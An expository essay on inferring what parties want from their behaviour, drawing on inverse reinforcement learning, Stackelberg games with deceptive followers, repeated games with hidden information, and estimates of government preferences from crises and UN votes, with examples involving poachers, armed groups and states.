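Armstrong and Mindermann argue that behaviour leaves open which outcomes an agent wants, a more basic question than the scale of its utility function. In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob, who has been betting very confidently. She has a full house, which beats every hand Bob could have except four tens. She can fold or call, and she calls. Perhaps she wants money and worked out from the cards that Bob was unlikely to have the tens. Or perhaps she wants to charm Bob by letting him win, and took his confidence as a sign that he had them. Either aim would explain her call, even though the two are exact opposites.

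Armstrong and Mindermann describe a party by a utility function and a planner, which is whatever turns the utility function into behaviour, including every bias and mistake. The observer sees only the resulting behaviour and can't separate the two, just as someone told that two numbers multiply to 12 can't tell whether they are 3 and 4 or 2 and 6. With the right planner, any utility function could produce any behaviour. Observing more doesn't help, even if the observer learns what the party would do in every possible situation.

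Take an armed group that attacks a fortified army post every spring and loses every time. It may want the post and overestimate its own strength. It may want martyrs, in which case it is planning well. Three stranger explanations fit too:

- The group wants nothing, and attacks out of a habit that has no connection with any aim.
- The group wants to do exactly what it does at every moment, and succeeds perfectly.
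- The group wants to do anything except what it does, and always picks the worst option by its own standards.

Scientists usually reject strange explanations because simpler ones are available. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the utility function and the planner. Running the planner on the utility function reproduces the behaviour, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest description of that behaviour. But adding a line or two of code turns that description into any of the three strange explanations, so all three are among the simplest explanations.

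A sensible explanation would probably be longer, because it has to specify the size of every bias. For example, people who have just thought about an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of their social security number, let it influence how much they will pay for something. The effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a complete account of a person's planner would have to include such details. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this part of the argument as a conjecture. They support it by pointing out that people disagree about what is rational, both between and within cultures, and that nobody has found a simple procedure for separating aims from errors.

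Another of their results doesn't need the conjecture. If we reverse both the utility function and the planner, so that the party wants the opposite but plans as if its wants were reversed, the behaviour stays the same and the program is hardly any longer. So we can't use simplicity to tell a party's aims from their exact opposite. These results all assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent one in which the right answer was very short.

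### Assumptions and other kinds of evidence

People judge each other's aims and mistakes every day, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions because they include a view of what counts as acting reasonably. The observer needs to supply some of these assumptions, and the practical question is how strong they should be.

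The logit model with a positive consistency parameter is one such assumption. It rules out a party that pursues its aims backwards, but it is too strict because it also rules out systematic bias. A more flexible method is to include particular biases in the planner and estimate them together with the utility function. Evans and colleagues did this for short-sighted planning and for a tendency to overvalue the immediate future. Another method starts from a party that errs only at random and lets an algorithm adjust the planner to fit the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann found an early attempt at this promising. They also warn that a wrong model of what people want can lead to disastrous decisions made with high confidence.

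Which explanation is right matters to someone who wants to change what the group knows or give its interests some weight, but it doesn't affect a forecast that the group will attack the post again next spring. If a mediator showed the group an accurate count of the garrison, it would probably give up the attack if it wanted the post, but not if it wanted martyrs. Its reaction would be useful evidence only if we assume that a well-informed group acts more or less sensibly. That assumption seems safe enough to dismiss the three strange explanations, but it helps much less in deciding between an aim and a common bias, such as whether a government that rejects a compromise values the land or is overconfident.

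Evidence about how a party reached its decision can reveal more about its aims than the action alone. In the poker example, Armstrong and Mindermann give two short programs that Alice might be following. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. Anyone who could read her program would know whether she wanted to win or lose. For an armed group, the nearest equivalent might be the minutes of a planning meeting. If the commanders expected to take the post, the attack was a mistake, and if they expected to lose, it had some other purpose.

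Even a program is evidence only if its labels mean what they appear to mean, and Armstrong and Mindermann point out that this is harder to establish for a human brain. Their argument shows that no algorithm can extract a party's aims from behaviour alone, however much data it has, and that whoever builds one has to decide what counts as a mistake. This doesn't make estimates of those aims arbitrary.

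### Choosing which situations to observe

An observer who knows the rule by which a party decides can still fail to infer its aims if they watch it in only one situation. Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, study an observer who moves first and then sees how the party responds, such as a ranger service that sets its patrols before poachers choose where to hunt. The poachers follow the logit model. The rangers estimate the poachers' utility function to choose better patrols, so the important error is the loss, which is how much worse the rangers do with patrols based on the estimate than with the best possible patrols.

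One of their proofs can be told as a story. Rangers patrol either the north bank or the south bank of a river, and poachers hunt in either the marsh or the forest. The rangers would prefer them to hunt in the marsh, where there are few elephants. One type of poacher goes to the marsh more often when the rangers are on the north bank, and another type does so when they are on the south bank. If the rangers divide their days equally between the banks, both types go to the marsh half the time, so the rangers could record any number of hunts without learning which type they face.

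Yet the difference between the types matters. With the utilities in the proof and a consistency parameter of 4, patrolling only the north bank sends the first type to the marsh 88% of the time and the second type only 12%. Rangers who keep dividing their time get 50% with either type, when they could have had 88%. Bergerault and colleagues prove that such a pair of types exists for any fixed patrol plan. No method that uses only the responses to that plan can guarantee a small loss with probability above one half.

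The rangers would learn more from a single day of patrolling only the north bank than from all those records. If the poachers then went to the marsh, the likelihood ratio would be 88 to 12, or about 7, in favour of the first type. Bergerault and colleagues propose an algorithm for choosing informative patrols. It begins with a warm-up phase that tries a planned mix of patrols. In each later round, it finds the utility function that best fits the responses so far, chooses the patrol plan whose response should most reduce the remaining uncertainty, and adds the new response to the data.

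After the warm-up, the loss falls at a rate of one over the square root of the number of observations, apart from logarithmic factors, so four times as many observations roughly halve it. The paper also proves that no method can improve on this rate in the hardest cases. The proof of this rate requires a warm-up that can be very long, because its length grows exponentially with the poachers' consistency and the size of their utilities. Very consistent poachers hardly ever visit their less preferred sites, which makes it hard to measure how much less they like those sites.

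Bergerault and colleagues tested the algorithm in a simulation of Lobéké National Park in Cameroon, which other researchers had built from records of elephant movements. The park is a five-by-five grid with 23 accessible cells. The rangers choose one of 23 ten-step patrol schedules or a random mixture of them, and the poachers choose one of the 23 accessible cells. A cell is worth more to the poachers if the hunting there is more valuable, and full patrol coverage takes away two thirds of that value. The algorithm has to estimate separate weights for hunting value, coverage, and the two combined.

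Bergerault and colleagues repeated the simulation with 50 random seeds and reported results after 1,600 poacher choices. They compared their algorithm with one that picked a random patrol plan every round and one that kept the same random plan throughout. Three other methods learned from players who had already learned to play the game well, which real rangers facing unknown poachers could not count on. On the rangers' original objective, the new algorithm did about as well as the best of these three. It had a clearer advantage when the rangers reused the estimate for ten other objectives, such as protecting particular areas. They had chosen these ten objectives from 500 random ones to differ from each other as much as possible. The warm-up made little difference in this park.

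The simulated poachers followed exactly the rule that the algorithm assumes, and the algorithm was given their consistency parameter. The experiment therefore shows the benefit of choosing what to observe, but it doesn't show that real poachers behave this way. The model also leaves out deception. The poachers respond only to the current patrol plan, with some random error, and never choose a cell to influence what the rangers will believe next month. Poachers who knew that the rangers were learning from them might avoid the best hunting ground for a few weeks, until the patrols moved elsewhere.

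## Reading a party that acts to mislead the observer

A party that knows someone is watching may act as if it had a different utility function. Suppose a force is about to attack either a northern or a southern town, and the observer thinks the two are equally likely. A force that aims north first moves north with probability 0.8. A force that aims south does so with probability 0.2, because a blocked road sometimes forces it to take a detour. If the observer sees a northward move, the probability that the force aims north rises from 0.5 to 0.8.

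But a south-aiming force may also move north to mislead the observer. If it imitates a north-aiming force half the time, it moves north with probability 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. After a northward move, the probability that the force aims north is then 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.5), or about 0.62. If a south-aiming force always imitates a north-aiming one, that probability is 0.5 and the observer learns nothing from the move.

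The observer therefore has to estimate how often the other side feints. Records of earlier campaigns help, because the observer eventually learns which town each force attacked. If 10 of the last 20 attacks on the southern town began with a northward move, the observer can use 0.5 in place of 0.2 without working out which of those moves were feints. With only 20 cases, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, which puts the probability of a northern attack between 0.53 and 0.73. The force may also change its habits once it knows the observer keeps such records.

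### The cost of a misleading route

Computer scientists call the choice of such routes deceptive path planning. The planner looks for a short route to its goal that keeps an observer unsure which goal it is. Suppose two towns are 60 km apart and each is 50 km from the force's base, so the point halfway between them is 40 km from the base. To keep the observer uncertain, the force can march 20 km towards the halfway point and then turn to its real target, for a total of 56 km, which is 12% longer than the direct route. To suggest the wrong target, it can march 20 km straight towards the other town before turning, for a total of 68 km, which is 37% longer than the direct route.

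On the shorter route, the force still has 36 km to go after it turns. The deception works only if the force can march that distance before the defenders can move their reserves. An ambiguous start is therefore less dangerous to an observer who can react quickly.

### Exploiting an observer that learns

If rangers learn from how poachers behave, the poachers have a reason to behave differently. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (Gan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) works out how much the rangers can lose as a result. In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds after seeing it. Here the rangers are the leader and can patrol one of two areas each day. The poacher is type A or type B, depending on black-market prices, and the rangers think the two types are equally likely.

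| Rangers patrol | Poacher enters | Value to rangers | Value to type A | Value to type B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area 1 | Area 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Area 1 | Area 2 | −1 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Area 2 | Area 1 | −1 | 3 | 1 |
| Area 2 | Area 2 | 0.99 | −1 | −1 |

Against a known type A, the rangers should patrol area 1 on three days out of four. The poacher then expects a payoff of 0 in either area. A tiny change in the patrols can make him choose area 1, which gives the rangers 1/2. Against a known type B, the rangers should divide their days equally between the two areas, which gives them 0.

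If the rangers learn the type by watching, a type A poacher does better by responding to every patrol plan as type B would. The rangers then divide their days equally, and he enters area 1. His expected payoff is 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × 3 = 1 instead of 0, and the rangers get 0 instead of 1/2.

Gan and colleagues found that the rangers can remove this incentive even if they can't detect the imitation. When a poacher behaves like type B, the rangers patrol area 1 just over half the time, so that a real type B prefers area 2. A type A imitating type B must then also enter area 2, where his expected payoff is 0.5 × 1/3 − 0.5 = −1/3. He does better by behaving like himself and getting 0. The change lowers the rangers' payoff against a real type B by about 0.005, but they get 1/2 against type A again. On average they get 0.2475, compared with 0 from the best patrol plan that treats both types alike.

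This remedy assumes that the poacher has to keep up the act. If the rangers fixed their patrols for the season and stopped watching, he could pass as type B while they were learning, then enter area 1 and collect his payoff of 1. An observer who gives a party better terms because it seems moderate should therefore make those terms depend on continued moderate behaviour.

Finding the best policy also gets much harder when there are many types. If followers are honest, the leader can quickly compute the best strategy against each one. Gan and colleagues prove that if followers can imitate other types, no fast algorithm can guarantee any useful fraction of the best result unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Exact methods remain practical when there are few types. The problem also becomes easy if the leader may choose at random among several strategies for each apparent type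 and ensures that no type gains by imitating another.

The leader sometimes gains from being deceived. Another example from the same paper can be read as a choice between arming and disarming. Each side gets −1 if both disarm and −2 if both arm. If only one arms, it gets 0 and the other gets −3. A leader who knows these values expects the follower to arm whatever the leader does, so both arm. If the follower behaves as if it valued mutual disarmament at 1, the leader commits to disarming. The follower then has to disarm too, to keep up the pretence, and both get −1 instead of −2.

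### Inventing a whole set of preferences

The poacher could only imitate types already on the rangers' list. Birmpas, Gan and colleagues (2020), in *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games*, let the follower act as if it had any payoff table. They prove that the follower can find the best false table in polynomial time, so the computation stays manageable as the game grows.

Their example could describe a donor that offers a grant to a district governor and decides how often to audit it. The donor gains 1 if it audits an accepted grant and 0 otherwise. The governor gains 1 from an unaudited grant, 0 from an audited one, and 0.1 from refusing. A donor that knew the governor's payoffs would audit with probability 0.9, the highest at which the governor does no worse by accepting than by refusing.

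Suppose the governor acts as if refusing were worth 0.99, by turning down every offer with more than a 1% chance of an audit. The donor learns to audit only 1% of the time. The governor then accepts, and his expected gain rises from 0.1 to 0.99, while the donor's falls from 0.9 to 0.01. The governor's refusals all fit a single payoff table, so a test for inconsistent behaviour would not expose him. Once the donor has agreed to his terms, the governor can simply do what is best for himself.

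Birmpas and colleagues also show that such manipulation is limited, because the leader always gets at least its maximin value, the most it can guarantee itself whatever the follower does. This protects an observer with a strong fallback, but the donor's maximin value is 0 because the governor can always refuse.

The follower's deception thus seems easier to compute than the leader's defense against it. But the follower in this model knows the leader's payoffs and how the leader learns. A government that misjudged what its opponent wanted could fake the wrong preferences and get a worse deal than if it had been honest.

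### Small sacrifices that hide an aim

Deception is cheap when a party only has to move slightly away from its best choice. Militia X, for example, bought mainly fuel when fuel was cheap and mainly food when food was cheap. Its purchases are exactly those that maximise the utility function √fuel + √food. The militia can hide this by responding less strongly to prices:

| Month 1 (fuel, food) | Month 2 (fuel, food) | Extra cost of the other month's purchase | Loss to the militia, in money |
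|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 2 | 2, 8 | 6 | 0 |
| 6, 3 | 3, 6 | 3 | 0.34 |
| 4, 4 | 4, 4 | 0 | 1.33 |

The third column shows the margin by which the true utility function passes Afriat's test. In the last row it barely passes, and the militia looks like a buyer that needs fuel and food in equal amounts. The last column gives the budget cut that would have hurt the militia as much as the deception did. Going halfway is equivalent to a cut only about a quarter as large as going all the way, because utility changes very little near the best choice.

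*How can a Radar Mask its Cognition?* (Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry, 2022) turns this idea into a procedure. The paper uses "margin" to mean how comfortably a utility function passes the test. The radar chooses how far to reduce the margin of its true utility function, and a computer finds the responses that do this with the least loss of performance. In simulations with 50 rounds of probing, the radar could largely hide its utility function with a small loss of performance, and the loss grew as it hid more. When the observer's measurements are noisy, the observer has to use a statistical test, and the radar picks responses that make the observer more likely to conclude, wrongly, that the radar isn't maximising anything.

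*Inverse-Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by the same three researchers, describes a radar that hides its budget instead of its utility function. The observer knows the radar's utility function and tries to estimate its budget, so the radar deliberately uses slightly more or less than its real limit. An armed group could do the equivalent by firing more rockets than it can replace, so that its stocks look larger.

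These results assume that the observer doesn't know about the masking and that the radar knows which method the observer uses. Pattanayak and colleagues leave the case of an observer who knows about the masking to later work. As long as the masking is incomplete, the true utility function still fits the data, so an observer who keeps every function that fits has not ruled it out. An observer who keeps only the function that fits by the widest margin has probably discarded the true one.

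### What deception cost in a simulated network

In *Deceptive Sequential Decision-Making via Regularized Policy Optimization*, Kim, Benvenuti and colleagues (2025) measured how much reward a party loses by using each of three kinds of deception. Diversionary deception leads the observer to any false conclusion. Targeted deception leads the observer to one particular false conclusion. Equivocal deception makes a true and a false explanation of the party's behavior look equally good.

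They simulated a computer network with five machines. In the simplest version, one machine does the real work and four are decoys. An attacker can compromise any machine to varying degrees, and the defender can wait, defend the machine or reset it. An observer records 500 runs of 500 steps, estimates the rewards with inverse reinforcement learning, and picks the machine that seems most valuable. Kim and colleagues repeated this 100 times for each setting and tried three learning algorithms. The table shows how an observer using a neural network did at the weakest setting they considered sufficient for each kind of deception:

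| Deception | Times the observer picked the real machine | Reward the defender kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99 or 100 of 100 | 100% |
| Diversionary | 0 of 100 | at least 98% |
| Targeted | 0 of 100 | at least 99.9% |
| Equivocal | 36 of 100 | at least 99.9% |

With targeted deception, the observer picked the intended decoy every time. But stronger deception did not always work better. At one of the higher diversionary settings, the observer found the real machine 42 times out of 100, more than the 20 that blind guessing would average.

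The decoys are probably a large part of why the defender loses so little. Each earns only 1% of what the real machine earns, so making them behave strangely barely reduces the defender's total earnings. A government that wants to hide which of two provinces it values may have no such decoys, because it would lose a lot by neglecting either one.

The observer in this experiment never suspects deception. Kim and colleagues mention observers who expect and react to deception as a subject for future work. If diversionary deception ensures that the real machine never looks the most valuable, an observer who knows this can rule out whichever machine does. Equivocal deception would be harder to exploit this way, because the real machine sometimes does look the most valuable.

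### How often to follow a move

An observer who suspects a feint still has to decide what to do. Suppose a defender sees the attacker's first move and then places its one reserve force at either town. The attack is worth 1 to the attacker if the reserve is at the other town and 0 if it is at the town under attack. A feint subtracts 0.2 from that value, and blocked roads no longer matter.

If the defender always followed the move, the attacker would always feint. If the defender ignored the move, the attacker would stop feinting, because a feint lowers its payoff by 0.2, and its moves would become reliable. In equilibrium, the defender follows the move with probability 0.6. An honest move is then worth 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 to the attacker, and a feint is worth 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. The attacker feints half the time, which leaves the defender's belief at 0.5.

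So the defender should follow the move more often than not, even though it learns nothing from the move. If it tossed a coin instead, the attacker could stop feinting and get 0.5. The defender stops half the attacks either way, but following the move 60% of the time keeps the attacker feinting, which reduces the attacker's payoff.

A larger loss from feinting doesn't make the attacker's move more informative unless the loss is as large as the value of the attack. If the loss were 0.6, the defender would follow the move 80% of the time and the attacker would still feint half the time. By contrast, a bluffer would have lost more than they gained from the garrison on the island.

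### Revealing an aim in part

When two sides meet repeatedly, a party that acts on its true aim gives the observer information to use later. In reports for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency between 1966 and 1968, later published as *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* (1995), Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler studied how much such a party should reveal. In their basic model, one side's gain is the other's loss. The informed side knows which of two payoff tables applies, while the other side knows only the probability of each. Both see every move, but the uninformed side doesn't see the payoffs. Payoffs are averaged over a very long series of encounters.

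Suppose an armed group raids one of two depots each night and a guard protects one of them. The group values only the northern depot or only the southern one, with equal probability. It gains 1 when it raids the depot it values while the guard is at the other. The payoff tables are below, with a row for each depot the group can raid and a column for each place the guard can be:

| | Values the north: guard in south | Values the north: guard in north | Values the south: guard in south | Values the south: guard in north |
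|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raid north | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Raid south | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If the group raided only the depot it values, the guard would soon stay there and the group would get nothing more. The group does best to choose a depot at random every night, whichever one it values. The guard then learns nothing about which depot that is, and also chooses at random. Half of the raids are on the depot the group doesn't value, and the guard stops half of the others, so the group gets an average of 1/4 a night.

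In other cases, a party does best by revealing some of the truth. Suppose the group aims to capture either a port or a mine, again with equal probability. Each month it prepares to capture one of the two, and the defender either reinforces one site or keeps its troops between them.

| Group's aim and preparation | Defender reinforces mine | Defender reinforces port | Defender stays central |
|---|---|---|---|
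| Aims at port, prepares for port | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Aims at port, prepares for mine | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| Aims at mine, prepares for port | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Aims at mine, prepares for mine | 0 | 4 | 2 |

If the group always prepares for its real target, the defender reinforces that target and the group gets 0. If its preparations are unrelated to its aim, the defender stays central. The group is as likely to be ready for the wrong target as for the right one, so it again gets 0 on average.

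The group can get 1 by preparing for its real target with probability 3/4 and for the other with probability 1/4. It chooses in the first month and repeats the same preparation every month after that. If the defender sees preparations for the port, it believes with probability 3/4 that the port is the target. On average, it then loses 1/4 × 4 = 1 by reinforcing the port, 3/4 × 2 − 1/4 × 2 = 1 by staying central, and 3 by reinforcing the mine. If it sees preparations for the mine, the probability that the port is the target falls to 1/4, and the losses are the same with the port and the mine swapped.

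Aumann and Maschler found a general rule. Let p be the probability that the observer gives to the first table, and let u(p) be what the informed side gets if it reveals nothing. If we stretch a string tightly over the curve of u(p), the string's height at p is the best long-run average the informed side can secure. In the depot example, the curve is p(1 − p), a single hump that the string touches everywhere, so the group reveals nothing. In the port example, the curve has two peaks of height 1, at 1/4 and 3/4, and falls to 0 between them, while the string runs straight from one peak to the other.

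The string is straight because the defender's beliefs have to average out to the starting belief. The group can move the defender's belief to 1/4 half the time and to 3/4 half the time, since these average to 1/2, but it can't move the belief to 3/4 every time if the defender knows its strategy. In the port example, a deceiver would want to be right in exactly three cases out of four, a record that might reasonably lead an observer to call the source fairly reliable.

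### A defence that needs no beliefs

We have assumed that the observer knows how often each type of party feints, which real observers usually don't. In the depot example, the guard can do just as well without this knowledge by keeping two tallies. It adds a point to the northern tally each night the group raids the north while the guard is in the south, and a point to the southern tally each night the group raids the south while the guard is in the north. Each tally is what a group that valued that depot would have gained so far.

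If only one account averages more than 1/4 a night, the guard goes to that depot. If both do, it chooses at random, with probabilities proportional to how far each average is above 1/4. A theorem David Blackwell published in 1956 implies that, over many nights, this rule pushes both averages towards 1/4 or below, whatever the group does. The guard can follow the rule without working out which depot the group values.

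*Non-Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) uses related ideas for conflicts in which every move changes the situation. Its main application is computer security, where an attacker may want to get payment details or to shut down machinery, and only the attacker knows which. The defender tries to stop the attacker from reaching its goal, so one side's gain is again the other's loss.

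The defender in this game can't simply update its beliefs by Bayes' rule, because it doesn't know how likely each type of attacker was to make the move it saw. That likelihood depends on how much each type is bluffing. The attacker knows its own strategy, so it can calculate what a defender who also knew that strategy would believe.

Zhang and colleagues have the defender solve an auxiliary problem called the dual game. Here the attacker chooses its intent at the start and receives a bonus or penalty for that choice on top of its ordinary reward. The defender tracks the bonus or penalty for each possible intent, where a Bayesian would track a probability. After each round, it updates these numbers using the attacker's move and the new state of the network, both of which it can see. Earlier results in game theory imply that an optimal defence in the dual game is also optimal in the original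 game. An exact solution would take too long to compute, so their algorithm uses linear programming to find approximate values at selected points.

### A thief who feints

Zhang and colleagues use an example to illustrate the benefit of learning during a conflict. A thief and a guard each choose between a museum and a gallery, twice. The thief takes 2/3 from an unguarded museum and 1/3 from an unguarded gallery, and half as much if the guard is there. Judging by old records, the thief prefers the gallery, which is false. A guard who trusts the records stands in the gallery both times, and the thief takes 4/3 from the museum. A guard who ignores them tosses a coin to choose where to stand the first time, so the thief goes to the museum and expects to take 1/2. The guard then concludes that the thief prefers the museum and protects it the second time, so the thief gets only 1/3 more, for an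 expected total of 5/6.

This thief never tries to deceive anyone. If he visited the gallery first, he would expect only 1/4 there, but the guard would then protect the gallery and leave him 2/3 in the museum. That makes 11/12, which is more than 5/6. The guard can reduce the damage by returning to where it saw the thief only seven times out of eight:

| Guard's method | Thief visits museum first | Thief visits gallery first |
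|---|---|---|
| Trusts the old records | 1.33 | 0.83 |
| Tosses a coin both times | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Always returns to where it saw the thief | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| Returns there 7/8 of the time | 0.875 | 0.875 |

The last method limits the thief to 0.875 whether he feints or not, and every other method in the table allows him more in the worst case. The guard still relies heavily on what it has seen, but not so heavily that the thief gains by misleading it.

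Zhang and colleagues simulated attacks on random maps of 6 to 10 conditions that an attacker might achieve, such as control of a certain computer. Each link between conditions was an exploit that succeeded 80% of the time unless the defender blocked it that round. The attacker had one of ten possible intents. Across 20 maps of each size, attackers scored lower on average against a defender using the new method than against one that had inferred a single fixed intent from old attack data.

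That fixed intent was generally wrong, so the comparison favours the new method. It shows that learning during an attack is better than relying on outdated information. A more informative comparison would be with a defender who updates beliefs by Bayes' rule using a rough guess at how often attackers feint, which real analysts could do fairly easily.

### When one act decides the outcome

Zhang and colleagues believe that their defender does well because an attacker eventually has to stop deceiving and pursue its real objective. This explanation is plausible in their simulations, where the attacker usually has to complete several steps and the defender can respond after each one. It also fits the depot example, where the group can't keep exploiting its secret without revealing it.

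The argument weakens when there are few encounters. If the group raids only once, it can go straight to the depot it values and expect 1/2 instead of 1/4, because nothing the guard learns afterwards matters. Aumann and Maschler showed that this extra gain per encounter shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of encounters. But they assumed equal stakes in every encounter. A group may hold back for years before a single large attack, as Hamas did before October 2023, and the observer learns from that attack too late to prevent it.

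Even a decisive act doesn't always reveal what a party intends. Zhang and colleagues cite Operation Fortitude, the Allied plan to keep Hitler expecting an invasion near Calais, as a real example of hidden intent. The Allies invented an army group in south-east England under General George Patton, with dummy equipment, false radio traffic and reports from double agents. After the Allies landed in Normandy on 6 June 1944, German commanders still expected a second, larger landing and kept strong forces near Calais for weeks. They would have seen a landing in Normandy whether it was the main attack or a diversion, so the likelihood ratio between the two seemed close to 1.

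An observer facing a possible surprise attack also has to be careful about treating quiet months as evidence. Suppose the observer sees a 10% chance that a neighbouring group is planning an attack, and a 5% chance that such a group would strike in any given month. Staying on alert costs 2 a month and prevents a loss of 1,000 if the attack comes. Without the alert, the expected loss in the first month is 0.1 × 0.05 × 1,000 = 5, so the alert is worthwhile. After ten quiet months, the probability that the group is planning an attack falls to about 6%, and after twenty it falls below 4%. The expected monthly loss is then slightly less than 2, so the observer ends the alert.

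But a group that knows this rule can wait for twenty months. Groups with and without a plan would then be equally quiet, so the probability should have stayed at 10%. The observer would stand down just when an attack was most likely, with an expected loss of 100 in the first month. It would do better to look for acts that a group planning an attack would be unwilling to take, such as handing over its rockets or letting inspectors destroy its tunnels.

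## Estimating what a government wants

Governments leave longer public records than most armed groups. They get into crises, vote at the United Nations and employ officials whose views outsiders can study. An observer can analyse past conduct, ask experts what different people inside the government want, or have a language model play the leader. A government that wants to mislead can distort all three kinds of evidence.

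### What crises reveal about payoffs

Suppose that on 100 comparable occasions, one state made a demand of another. The target gave in 60 times and resisted 40 times. When the target resisted, the challenger fought 10 times and backed down 30 times. We want to know how bad the targets thought a war would be.

Let giving in be worth 0 to a target, keeping what it has be worth 1, and war be worth w, which varies between targets along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A target that resists faces a one-in-four chance of war and otherwise keeps what it has, so resisting is worth 0.25w + 0.75. The target therefore resists whenever w is above −3. Since 40% of targets resisted, the average value of war to them must be about −3.25. Assuming that the targets who resisted preferred war to giving in would put the average at about −0.25, which greatly understates how much targets feared war.

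Lewis and Schultz (2003), in *Revealing Preferences*, built a statistical method on this kind of reasoning. They model a crisis as a game in which each state has private information about its payoffs. The challenger decides whether to make a demand, and the target decides whether to resist. If the target resists, the challenger fights or backs down. A challenger that dreads war is less likely to make a demand, so the target learns something about the challenger's payoffs when it makes one. A computer searches for the average payoffs that make the recorded outcomes most likely, assuming both sides play an equilibrium.

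The answer depends on assumptions that we can't check against the records. If we assumed a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1, the average value of war in our example would be about −3.5. Lewis and Schultz say that analysts generally need several such assumptions to determine the payoffs. If trading partners rarely fight, for instance, trade may make war worse or peace better, and we can't tell which from the outcomes alone. Lewis and Schultz also contrasted their model with a rival one and attributed the difference to signalling. Wand (2006), in *Comparing Models of Strategic Choice*, attributed it instead to the models' different assumptions about the distribution of types.

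Estimating payoffs is also difficult because the same payoffs can support several equilibria. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco, in *Estimating signaling games in international relations*, tested the usual techniques on artificial data from a standard crisis game. The techniques frequently failed to recover the payoffs used to generate the data, however large the sample. The paper proposes three estimators that did better.

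### The price of backing down

Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco (2018), in *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace*, estimated one part of a government's utility function, the penalty its leader suffers for backing down in a dispute. Their model accounts for the fact that leaders foresee this penalty, called an audience cost. Many researchers had thought this foresight made the cost impossible to measure, because leaders who faced a large one would never back down.

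In their game, two countries each choose a peaceful act, a threat or an attack every month. The more hostile of the two acts determines whether the next month begins in peace, crisis or war. A country incurs its audience cost if it de-escalates during a dispute while its opponent does not. The model also accounts for trade, democracy, military strength and the ordinary cost of threatening or attacking. The data cover 179 pairs of countries over the 180 months from 1993 to 2007, and about 97% of the acts are peaceful.

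A higher audience cost, the penalty a leader suffers for backing down, gives a leader a reason to avoid starting disputes. It also leads opponents to expect the leader to stand firm, which encourages the leader to start them, and this second effect was usually stronger. Counting each pair of countries once in each direction, a higher audience cost made a country start more disputes in 81% of cases and made its opponent back down more often in 75%. It still made peace more likely in 65%, mainly because opponents started fewer disputes. These figures are implications of the fitted game, not observations of how countries behaved after their audience costs rose.

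Many earlier studies used a country's democracy score as a stand-in for its audience cost. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco found a correlation of only about 0.2 between the two. South Korea's audience cost was close to North Korea's, possibly because voters who live with a permanent enemy give their leader more freedom. An observer who assumed a democratic leader's public vow is always more binding than a dictator's would often be wrong.

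The method is less suited to a government with something to hide. Lewis and Schultz allow a demand to reveal a challenger's type, but in the monthly game each country's private information is drawn at random again each month, so no country has a lasting secret. If a government had spent fifteen years hiding its readiness to fight for an island, the estimates would show it as having peaceful payoffs. The researchers also had to assume how much countries value the future, because the data could hardly identify it, just as the armed group's patience could not be inferred from its journey.

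Crisis data are most useful for estimating base rates, such as how often governments in a given position resist a demand or abandon a threat. These rates can serve as the likelihoods in Bayes' rule. The data are much less useful for estimating what the current president would accept in a particular dispute.

### Positions from United Nations votes

Crises are rare, but most governments vote in the UN General Assembly many times a year. *Estimating Dynamic State Preferences from United Nations Voting Data* (Bailey, Strezhnev and Voeten, 2017) uses votes from 1946 to 2012 to place each state on a single scale, which reflects its position towards the US-led liberal order. Each resolution has two thresholds on this scale. States below both tend to vote one way, states above both tend to vote the other way, and states in between tend to abstain. A computer finds the positions and thresholds that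 best fit the recorded votes.

A simpler measure is how often two states vote alike, but this changes with the agenda. Suppose a government agrees with the United States on 60% of disarmament resolutions and 10% of Middle East resolutions. If the agenda is split evenly between the two topics, they agree 35% of the time. If four fifths of the resolutions concern the Middle East, they agree only 20% of the time, although neither government has changed its position. Bailey and colleagues use information about the content of resolutions to avoid this error. When the same resolution comes back a year later, they can hold its thresholds fixed, so a different vote counts as a change in the state's position.

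The votes are still a selective record. Hug (2012) points out in *What's in a vote?* that the Assembly adopts the largest share of its decisions without a recorded vote. The scale is therefore based on the subjects that states chose to contest in public.

Even a clear movement on the scale can have more than one cause. Game Theory 101's *How have ideological differences in the General Assembly evolved over time?* puts Russia between New Zealand and Japan in 1992, just after the Soviet Union collapsed, and reports that Russia has drifted away from the United States in recent years. Russia's new leaders in 1992 may have wanted what Western governments wanted, but they also needed Western loans, which gave them a reason to vote with those governments even if they disagreed.

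### Votes for sale

General Assembly resolutions are not binding, so a government loses little by voting for a position it dislikes. Since the mid-1980s, US law has required the State Department to report how countries vote on issues important to the United States, and the US aid agency to consider those votes when it pays out aid. All of these important resolutions pass comfortably, as Carter and Stone (2014) note in *Democracy and Multilateralism*, so the United States is paying to look less isolated.

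Democracies supported the US position on important votes 41% of the time, and other states 29% of the time. This doesn't show that democracies agree with the United States more. A government that dislikes the US position more may still be likelier to vote for it, if its aid depends more on its vote. Suppose an elected government would lose 3 units of popularity by voting with Washington and a dictator only 1, and each receives aid worth 10 units. If the elected government thinks its vote raises its chance of getting the aid by 40 percentage points, it expects to gain 4 units and lose 3, so it votes with Washington. The dictator hosts an important base, so Washington is unlikely to cut him off. If his vote raises his chance by only 5 points, he expects to gain 0.5 units and lose 1, so he votes against.

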